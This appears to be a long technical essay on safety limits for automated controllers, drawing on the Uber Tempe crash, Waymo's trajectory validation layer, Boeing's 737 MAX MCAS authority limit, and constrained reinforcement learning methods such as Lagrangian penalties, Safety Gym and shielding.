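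The formula also does not prevent some crashes when the rear car has better brakes, a case outside the original proof. Suppose the rear car is doing 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is doing 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². Ignoring response time, the formula gives a gap of 6.25 m, the difference between the two stopping distances. But the rear car gains 12.5 m on the front one before their speeds match, so it hits the front car while both are still moving. The revised formula covers this case by also calculating the smallest gap during braking.

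Other road users may not follow the rules either. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the proofs depend on every road user meeting certain constraints. The fifth rule helps by requiring the car to avoid other people's mistakes where it can, but it cannot guarantee success. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS more as a way of breaking safety down into checkable conditions than as a way of driving. This seems a fair account of its value, because investigators can ask after a crash which condition failed.

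Sensing errors, software bugs and hardware failures can still cause accidents under RSS. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends the rules to cars with human drivers, acknowledges this.

### The crash in Tempe

Errors in perception played a large part in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed its last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

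| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | No prediction, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
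| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as one. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was steadily crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators for that possibility.

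At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and it detected an emergency. It then did nothing for a second, because Uber had programmed it to suppress braking while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber told the investigators it did this because it was concerned that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software calculated that the braking it was allowed to use could not prevent the collision. Its design ruled out hard braking in that case, even to make the impact less severe, so it sounded a warning and began to slow the car gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

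At 43 mph, a car travels about 19 m during a one-second delay, and this car had only about 22 m left. Uber's software also limited braking to 7 m/s², although the car could manage about 9 m/s² on that road, and it limited jerk, the rate at which braking could increase, to 5 m/s³. At that rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the 1.2 seconds remaining. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking within those limits without the delay would have reduced the impact speed only to the low or middle thirties in mph. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which, without the delay, would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. A limit on jerk makes ordinary rides smoother, but emergency braking needs a much looser limit.

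### The disabled brakes and the distracted operator

The Volvo came with a factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system drove. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 simulations and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Braking is worthwhile even when a car cannot stop in time, because slowing down can give a pedestrian time to walk clear, as it did in those 17 simulations.

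These figures come from the manufacturer and assume perfect sensors. Volvo specified the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, about as fast as the car was going. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

That left the operator as the main protection. She had a clear view of the road, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. But the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The software gave her no alert when it began to suppress braking.

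The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Each car had carried two people until the autumn of 2017, when Uber removed the second after simplifying how events were recorded, which let it run more cars. Uber had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Research cited in the report finds that people monitor automation badly and get worse at noticing failures as these become rarer. A person is therefore a poor replacement for an automatic safeguard, especially when the automation usually works.

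### False alarms

Uber delayed braking in its own software because it was concerned about false alarms. It made a separate decision to disable Volvo's safety system, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no way to decide between conflicting commands. Volvo's system made its own decisions from a radar and a camera, but it wasn't fully independent. It shared the brakes with Uber's controller, and engaging that controller switched Volvo's system off.

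The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in a system under development, so the crash doesn't show that false alarms never justify weakening a safeguard. But the NTSB concluded that Uber removed a layer of protection by disabling Volvo's system without replacing everything it could do, and increased the risk further by designing the car not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. Delayed braking would have been less dangerous with Volvo's system running or with an attentive operator. Uber had weakened all these protections by the night of the crash, for different reasons, and each change made the others more dangerous.

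False alarms put engineers under pressure to weaken a safeguard. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once in 100,000 miles, and its software wrongly reports one every 1,000 miles. The car will brake hard needlessly a hundred times for each real emergency. Its engineers will hear about the needless stops every week and may never see the emergency. Needless braking can also cause accidents, because the driver behind doesn't expect it. Another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, although the investigators don't attribute these to false alarms. We can't tell from one fatal crash how many collisions the suppression prevented.

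Uber had better ways to deal with the problem than waiting a full second. Software can brake moderately and alert the operator at once while it confirms a hazard. Uber also later resolved the conflict with Volvo's system by moving its own radars to a different frequency and setting rules for which system's braking command should take priority. It phased out the suppression and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. According to Uber, in a simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and prevented the collision.

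### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, describes a separate check on its learned planner in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A generative model proposes a trajectory, and an onboard validation layer verifies it. The model also represents the road explicitly, as objects, their attributes and a map of the lanes, which gives the validation layer more definite information to use than the network's internal numbers. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

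This is close to the idea behind RSS, but Waymo says the layer is AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so the check itself may contain learned errors. It is also unclear how independent the check is. According to the 2025 account, the same decoder generates trajectories and produces signals for validating them, so one error could affect both. Waymo doesn't say whether the layer has its own sensors, or how often it rejects a safe trajectory, which would show how much pressure its engineers face to loosen it.

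Waymo's training follows much of the 2020 proposal. The driving model learns by trial and error in a simulator, where a separate model called the Critic checks for problems with safety, smooth progress and comfortable braking, much like the three terms of the imagined reward. The Critic also flags poor driving on real roads, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data. A new version goes into service only after simulation and a safety review. However, the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model. Waymo warns that without a good Critic the driving model would be "grading its own homework", and sharing an underlying model leaves some of that risk.

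Waymo has commercial reasons to publicise this design. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) links the first account to criticism after the company's cars killed several pets. In August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that competitors are adding risk by relying more on single end-to-end systems, which turn sensor readings directly into driving commands. He argued that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Hallucination is a reason to add a separate check, but a learned check could hallucinate too.

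The driving record is better evidence than the design, though it also comes from the company. Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. By August 2026 they had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. People would have about seven fatal accidents over that distance, according to the rounded figures in the 2017 paper. The record is therefore long enough for a rough comparison with human drivers, but it is less than a hundredth of the 30 billion miles needed to show that a car is a thousand times safer. Waymo has also retrained its software repeatedly during that time.

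## The Boeing 737 MAX: an authority limit that repeated commands defeated

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, was fixed software that did not learn and had no score to improve. In two crashes that killed 346 people, it acted as designed on a false sensor reading. The case matters for learned controllers because Boeing's argument that MCAS was safe relied on an authority limit. The limit applied to each command separately, and the software could issue another command five seconds after a pilot had corrected the last one.

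### What MCAS moved

The MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737, in redesigned housings. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing's early tests showed that the new engines and housings pushed the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives two reasons for adding MCAS. Certification rules don't allow the pitch controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, and the MAX had to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots wouldn't need simulator training.

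MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise and lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser. To avoid pulling or pushing for long, they "trim" the aircraft, using switches on the control wheel to run an electric motor that tilts the whole stabiliser. MCAS used the same motor. From level, the stabiliser can tilt 4.2° nose-down and 12.9° nose-up.

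The software activated only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. It then tilted the stabiliser by an amount that depended on the measured angle and Mach number, and tilted it back once the angle had fallen far enough. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with their trim switches.

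Pulling back on the column, a pilot's most natural reaction to a dropping nose, no longer stopped the stabiliser motor. On earlier 737s, pulling back interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. On the MAX, Boeing disabled this cutout whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling it up.

### From 0.6° to 2.5°

In late 2012, Boeing used a flight simulator to assess what would happen if MCAS ran without cause up to its limit, which was then 0.6°. Boeing rated the hazard "major", the second lowest of four levels. A major failure significantly reduces safety margins or increases the crew's workload. At the next level, "hazardous", the crew may be unable to do their tasks accurately or completely. The lower rating meant Boeing didn't have to trace every failure that could set off MCAS, or work out how failures might combine.

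Flight tests later showed that MCAS needed to move the stabiliser further at low speed. In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5° at low Mach numbers, falling to 0.65° at high ones. KNKT reports that Boeing kept the rating because the high-speed case was the more severe and had hardly changed. That argument is reasonable for a single command, but the low-speed limit was now more than four times the original figure.

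It is unclear whether pilots tried the full 2.5° in the simulator. One passage of the Indonesian report describes a low-speed test up to that maximum, with the hazard rated minor by Boeing, but a later passage says the simulations covered only 0.6°. The NTSB says pilots re-evaluated the hazard in the simulator after the change, but doesn't give the angle. Boeing told flight-test staff at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the wider range. But it didn't update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so KNKT concludes that the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change.

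### How the commands added up

When a pilot used the trim switches, MCAS stopped and reset. If the angle of attack still read high five seconds later, it issued a new command, again up to the full limit. The design assumed that any pilot who touched the switches would keep using them until the aircraft was back in trim, but even a brief touch reset MCAS.

Let L be the limit on one command and c the amount the pilot takes back after each. Immediately after the nth command, the stabiliser has moved

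D = nL − (n − 1)c

The authority limit restricts L but places no limit on n or D. If the pilot takes back everything, c equals L and D never exceeds L. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single one, because they assumed exactly this. If the pilot only touches the switch and takes back almost nothing, the commands simply add up. Starting from a level stabiliser, the totals are:

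| Full commands | Total with a limit of 0.6° | Total with a limit of 2.5° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6° | 2.5° |
| 2 | 1.2° | 5.0°, past the physical stop at 4.2° |
| 7 | 4.2°, at the physical stop | Past the stop since the second command |

Two permitted commands therefore total more than the stabiliser's entire nose-down range and more than eight times the 0.6° in the original assessment. Even under the original limit, the stabiliser could have reached the stop after seven commands, so the problem already existed before the higher limit made it worse.

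Partial correction only delays the result. A pilot who reverses 2° of every 2.5° command leaves half a degree each time, and the fifth command reaches the stop. Each correction may feel adequate because it removes most of the force on the column.

According to KNKT, the crew could trim for long enough to cancel each command, move two cutout switches that disconnect the trim motor, or stop using the electric trim, which would prevent the reset. The last option would have left one command uncorrected. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals with the FAA's agreement, so a crew had no reason to think their own corrections were allowing the next command.

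### One sensor and a three-second response

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes on either side of the nose that turn with the airflow. It also has two flight control computers, but only one ran MCAS on a given flight, and that computer read only the vane on its own side. A single vane that read too high could therefore start MCAS and keep restarting it.

The "major" rating made this acceptable. The permitted rate for a major failure is one in 100,000 flight hours. For a hazardous one it is one in 10 million, which KNKT says generally requires measurements from two sensors. The investigators estimated that the MAX's vanes had failed about once in a million hours, assuming that 250 aircraft with two vanes each had flown 2,000 hours apiece. That rate meets the limit for a major failure but not for a hazardous one, though it is based on a single failure. Boeing's longer record, covering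 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, shows 25 activations of the 737's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall. Vane failures caused most of them. This is about one in 10 million hours, close to the stricter limit.

The vanes were therefore fairly reliable, and better ones would not have solved the problem. Even at one failure in 10 million hours, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft each flying 2,000 hours a year would have about one false reading a year, so every aircraft has to be able to survive one.

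Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, retrim at once and follow the procedures they had memorised. Following FAA guidance, it allowed three seconds for the response. The trim motor moves the stabiliser by 0.81° in that time and takes about nine seconds to move it the full 2.5°. If a pilot used the trim switches after three seconds, the movement would stop at 0.81°, so raising the limit from 0.6° to 2.5° would make little difference.

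On the first accident flight, the captain responded to the first MCAS activation in less than two seconds by pulling the column, which no longer stopped the trim motor. MCAS ran for ten seconds before he used the trim switches.

The simulator tests were also quieter than a real sensor failure, because Boeing moved the stabiliser directly and watched how pilots responded, without simulating the cause. A false vane reading that activates MCAS also sets off the stick shaker and makes the airspeed and altitude displays disagree, but the NTSB found that Boeing had not simulated these effects together with an MCAS activation. The stick shaker's noise may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheels beside the pilots, which turn whenever the stabiliser moves.

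One warning that might have helped was missing. Boeing had specified that all MAX aircraft should show an alert when the readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes differed by at least 10° for ten seconds. But the delivered software showed it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. About a fifth of airlines had, but Lion Air, which operated the first aircraft to crash, was not among them. Boeing found the error in 2017 and decided the correction could wait for a software update planned for 2020.

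### The two accidents

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left vane on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21° too high, most likely because a repair company had calibrated it wrongly. An installation test should have revealed the error. The investigators couldn't establish whether the engineer had done the test properly, and the photographs he supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft.

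That evening's crew was the first to encounter the fault. They identified the unwanted trim after 12 activations and 3 minutes 40 seconds, moved the cutout switches, and flew on to Jakarta trimming by hand. The captain reported that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, but didn't mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches, so the next crew had no warning.

They took off on the morning of 29 October as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds once the flaps were up, and again after the crew trimmed. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. After they retracted them, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain kept control by trimming repeatedly, then handed over to the first officer without telling him how much trim the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little after each activation, so the uncorrected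 nose-down trim accumulated. Near the end he was pulling with a force of 103 pounds (47 kg). The certification rules allow at most 75 pounds for a short time with two hands, and 10 pounds for longer periods. All 189 people on board died.

On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots to set the trim switches to cutout and leave them there. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, the left vane on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 suddenly read 74.5°, 59.2° more than the right one. According to the NTSB, MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds and the captain reversed only part of the movement. He fully countered the second activation, but the aircraft stayed out of trim. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

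The cutout switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The stabiliser stayed where it was, and the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold the aircraft level. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests the switches were back in their normal position. MCAS activated again five seconds later and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board. The switches would have been a better safeguard if they had cut off the software's access to the trim motor without cutting off the pilots' access.

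### Design, maintenance and crew action

KNKT lists nine contributing factors for the Lion Air accident and states that their order doesn't indicate their importance. They cover the assumptions about pilots, the single vane, the missing alert and training, the faulty calibration, the incomplete record of the previous flight, and the crew's handling of the emergency. Elsewhere, KNKT says more directly that the "aircraft design should not have allowed this situation."

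Ethiopia's investigators blamed the crash almost entirely on the aircraft's design. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* quotes the single probable cause given in their December 2022 report: repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false angle-of-attack reading, and an activation that the crew could not recover from. Flightradar24 notes that the listed contributing factors concern MCAS, the MAX's certification, and Boeing's training and manuals, and that the report doesn't address the crew's actions.

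The NTSB commented that the causes should include the crew's management of the event. The Ethiopian bureau left the NTSB's comments out of its report, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. French investigators also questioned the findings, according to Key.Aero. The NTSB also disagreed with the bureau about the vane, concluding that it had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird. It said the finding that crews lacked information on MCAS was misleading, because Boeing had sent that information to every MAX operator four months before the crash.

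In the United States, the argument was about Boeing and the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes the committee's majority staff, who blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's Republicans called the report "partisan".

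The evening flight to Jakarta partly supports both sides. It shows that a crew could save the aircraft, so the NTSB had good reason to want the pilots' actions examined. But that crew responded to the first activation within two or three seconds, as Boeing had assumed, and still needed 3 minutes 40 seconds to work out what was wrong. Pilots who did not know about MCAS were a weak safeguard against it, much like the operator watching a screen in Tempe. The dispute over the vane has little bearing on the authority limit, since MCAS would have responded to a bad reading in the same way whether a bird or a repair company had caused it.

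### The redesign

Boeing described three changes to the Indonesian investigators. Each removes a different flaw, and each leaves something to check:

| Flaw | Change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One false reading could start MCAS | The software compares both vanes, and MCAS stays off if they differ by 5.5° or more | Both vanes could be wrong by a similar amount |
| Each reset allowed another full command | MCAS activates once for each period of high angle of attack | The software could wrongly decide that one period has ended and another has begun |
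| The total could exceed what pilots could hold with the column | MCAS can never command more than the pilots can counteract by pulling back | Boeing could overestimate how much control the column gives |

The vanes differed by about 21° on the Lion Air flight and 59.2° on the Ethiopian one, so the first change alone would have kept MCAS off on both flights. That change doesn't protect against an error that affects both vanes equally, such as the same calibration mistake on each. In that case MCAS could still activate, but only once and only as far as the pilots could counteract. Boeing said the changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again". That claim is well founded for a single false vane, provided the software works as described.

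With two sensors, the software can detect that they disagree but not which one is right, so it has to disable the function that depends on them. This is acceptable on the MAX because the aircraft needs MCAS only at high angles of attack, which crews rarely encounter, and the pilots can fly without it. A machine that needed such a function continuously would require at least a third sensor, to outvote a faulty one, or a safe way to stop.

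The third change also replaces a fixed angle with a limit based on what the pilots can counteract. Whether they can counteract a 2.5° movement depends on where the stabiliser already is, how fast the aircraft is flying and how hard the pilot is already pulling, so the useful measure is how much control the pilots have left after the command.

For other controllers, a limit must cover the accumulated effect of all commands and must hold when the sensor is wrong. In the formula above, the designer should set a maximum for D as well as L, and measure D from the last position at which the aircraft was in trim. The count should return to zero only when the aircraft is back in trim, not whenever someone touches a switch. The fans and valves that cooled Google's servers needed a fixed range as well as a cap on each step, because small steps can add up.

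For the second half of the rule, the designer can assume the worst reading a sensor could give and check that the limit still holds. MCAS would have failed this check on paper, because a vane stuck at a high reading triggered both the first command and each repeat. The limit should depend on a separate measurement, as the elevator's governor depends on its own rope and wheel. On the MAX, the limit could have used the stabiliser's position, since a broken vane doesn't make that measurement wrong.

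## Simulated agents trained under safety constraints

MCAS followed written rules, so an engineer could have worked out on paper what it would do with a vane stuck at a high reading. A neural network trained by trial and error has no written rules to check, so researchers have tried to build limits into the training. Some set a limit on unsafe behaviour and raise the penalty while the learner exceeds it. Others put a component between the learner and the machine that blocks unsafe actions. They test both approaches mostly on simulated robots, which can crash without hurting anyone.

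Researchers usually describe the learner's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The goal of training is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

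A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step and keeps it separate from the reward. With r for reward and c for cost, the task is to

maximise E[Σr] subject to E[Σc] ≤ d

The sums run over one episode, meaning one attempt at the task. E is the expected value, or the average over many episodes, and the designer chooses the limit d.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this as the standard way to specify safety for learners. They prefer it to a fixed penalty because the right penalty is hard to set in advance, as the elevator example showed, and one that is too severe may stop the learner from learning anything. Even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy doesn't keep the learner safe during training.

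### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed penalty with one that changes during training. It looks for the policy π and the multiplier λ that solve

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[Σr] − λ(E[Σc] − d)

If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ makes the whole expression as low as you like. If the policy keeps to the limit, the lowest value is the reward alone, because either λ is set to zero or the bracket is already zero. The best solution is therefore the policy with the highest reward within the limit.

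In practice, the program alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ. *Improving Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method* (2021) gives the usual adjustment, in which J is the cost measured over recent episodes and η sets the step size:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J − d))

The multiplier rises while the learner exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. For the elevator's 30 m trip, with no speed limit, an acceleration limit of 1 m/s² and η set to 2, the method might start with λ at 1. The best acceleration is then 3.1 m/s², which is 2.1 m/s² over the limit, so λ rises to 5.2 and the acceleration falls to 1.03 m/s². Further adjustments slowly bring λ towards √30, the value the designer previously had to calculate.

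But λ rises only after the program has measured a cost above the limit, so a learner that starts with λ at zero must break the limit before the method can correct it. This does little harm in a simulator, but it is a serious drawback for a machine that learns while people are using it.

### Ninety-nine smooth trips and one bad one

A limit on expected cost can also permit rare, severe harm, however well the agent is trained. Suppose an elevator makes 100 trips. Ninety-nine have a cost of 0, but one throws everyone in the car to the floor and has a cost of 2,500. The average cost is 25, so the policy satisfies a limit of 25.

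The same thing happens on a smaller scale if the elevator makes equal numbers of 3 m and 120 m trips under an average limit of 1 m/s². The Lagrangian method settles on a single λ for both, which gives 0.45 m/s² on the short trips and 1.55 m/s² on the long ones. The average is exactly 1 m/s², but the long trips are rougher than the designer wanted.

Ray and colleagues mention several stricter constraints. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost reaches a set level. If at most 0.5 per cent of trips may cost 100 or more, the elevator fails, because 1 per cent of its trips do. If the limit is 1 per cent, it passes, and would still pass if each bad trip cost 250,000. Conditional value at risk accounts for severity by averaging the costs of the worst share of episodes. Over the worst 5 per cent of trips, the elevator's average cost is 500, far above 25. A designer can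 also limit the expected cost in each state separately, so that safe behaviour in one state can't offset dangerous behaviour in another.

The simplest remedy is to set d to zero. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero allows no bad trips. But a limit of zero is hard to train for. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports that Lagrangian methods could not reach a reasonable reward with a limit of zero instead of the usual 25, and attributes this to unstable training. One possible cause is that the measured cost can never be below the limit of zero, so the formula for λ lets it rise but never fall, and the penalty may eventually outweigh any reward.

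More recent work still uses the stricter limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero for all ten constrained methods it compares, and reports each method's probability of being safe alongside its reward. This probability measures how often a policy fails but not how severe the failures are.

### What the early benchmark showed

Ray and colleagues tested the Lagrangian method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that the AI company OpenAI released in November 2019. According to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the tasks were meant to measure progress towards learners that respect safety constraints during training. A robot has to move to a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

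Each step counts as 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. An episode has 1,000 steps and the limit was an average of 25 per episode, so a robot could be unsafe for 2.5 per cent of the time. It could also be unsafe for one whole episode if it did nothing unsafe in the next 39.

The researchers compared two ordinary learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at every update. Averaged over 18 tasks, with three training runs on each, and expressed relative to PPO, the results were:

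| Method | Reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly satisfied the limit by the end of training, but they gave up at least two-thirds of the reward and still accumulated about a quarter of PPO's safety cost along the way. CPO earned more reward because it kept exceeding the limit. With a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned a relative reward of 0.00, so it was safe largely because it did hardly any of the task. The researchers tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that the figures don't show the best each could achieve.

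Other tests were less favourable to the Lagrangian method. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO both broke the limit during training and after their policies had settled. It used two of the Safety Gym tasks and a limit of 20, so its results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) introduced a successor benchmark that includes speed limits. In one task, which gives a simulated runner a speed limit, PPO's violations came to almost 37 times the permitted total. Eight other algorithms stayed within that total or exceeded it by about 1 per cent, but earned only 25 to 48 per cent of PPO's reward. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because the speed limit rules out the speed that earned PPO such a high reward.

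Ray and colleagues point out that learners that keep no record of past experience and have no model of the world must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Avoiding those events during training therefore requires some knowledge of the danger beforehand.

### Shields

A shield supplies that knowledge. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute one from a formal specification of what must never happen and a simplified model of how the world can behave. Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second and, while a valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

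They write these requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true always, at the next step or eventually. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the controller sets the valve and an opponent chooses the flows. It finds every state from which the controller can stay safe whatever the opponent does. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another such state.

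In the tank, the shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and up to 6 litres can flow in during that time with nothing flowing out, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 100. A rule that only closed the valve at 99 litres would act too late. The shield also lets the valve close only when the tank holds at least 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away before the valve may open again. The elevator's control barrier function also restricts actions before a limit is reached, but it works with continuous positions and speeds, whereas a shield works with a finite list of states.

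The guarantee depends on the model. If the inflow can actually reach 3 litres a second, a valve opened at 93 litres can admit 9 litres and overflow the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their method. But the model only has to cover what matters for safety. For the tank, it can leave out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the learner has to find out.

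A shield can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, much as the cooling controller discarded forbidden commands before choosing among the rest. Or it can act afterwards, by checking the chosen action and replacing it if it is unsafe, so it can also protect a policy that has finished training.

Alshiekh and colleagues tried both on simple simulated tasks. A car learning to drive round a block never crashed with a shield, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In a small grid with walls and bombs, an unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe moves never reached the maximum reward, but a shielded one did. Shielding made no difference to the score in the submarine game Seaquest, though it prevented the submarine from running out of oxygen.

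*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a newer test. An agent has to avoid slipping into lava, and a shield blocks moves whose risk exceeds a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training with few violations, which occurred because both thresholds allow a small risk. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training, so its reward gave little indication of its safety.

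### Taking the shield away

A designer can use a shield during training, in service, or both. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, a shield that corrects actions during training has to stay on afterwards. If the learner receives the ordinary reward after a correction, an unsafe proposal can earn as much as a safe one, so the finished policy may still propose many unsafe actions. Penalising corrected actions discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that training will eliminate them.

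In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured how much this matters. They trained controllers to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone, round a figure of eight in five seconds. Perfect tracking would earn 250 points. The permitted area was 5 per cent smaller than the figure of eight, so a controller that followed the path closely would keep running into the boundary. A safety filter predicted the drone's motion 20 steps ahead and made the smallest correction that would keep it within the limits.

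Some controllers trained without the filter, with or without a penalty for breaking a limit. Others trained with it and paid a penalty proportional to the square of each correction. The researchers trained every version five times and tested it from 100 starting points, with the filter on and then off:

| Training | Score, filter on | Score, filter off | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
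| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best penalty | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

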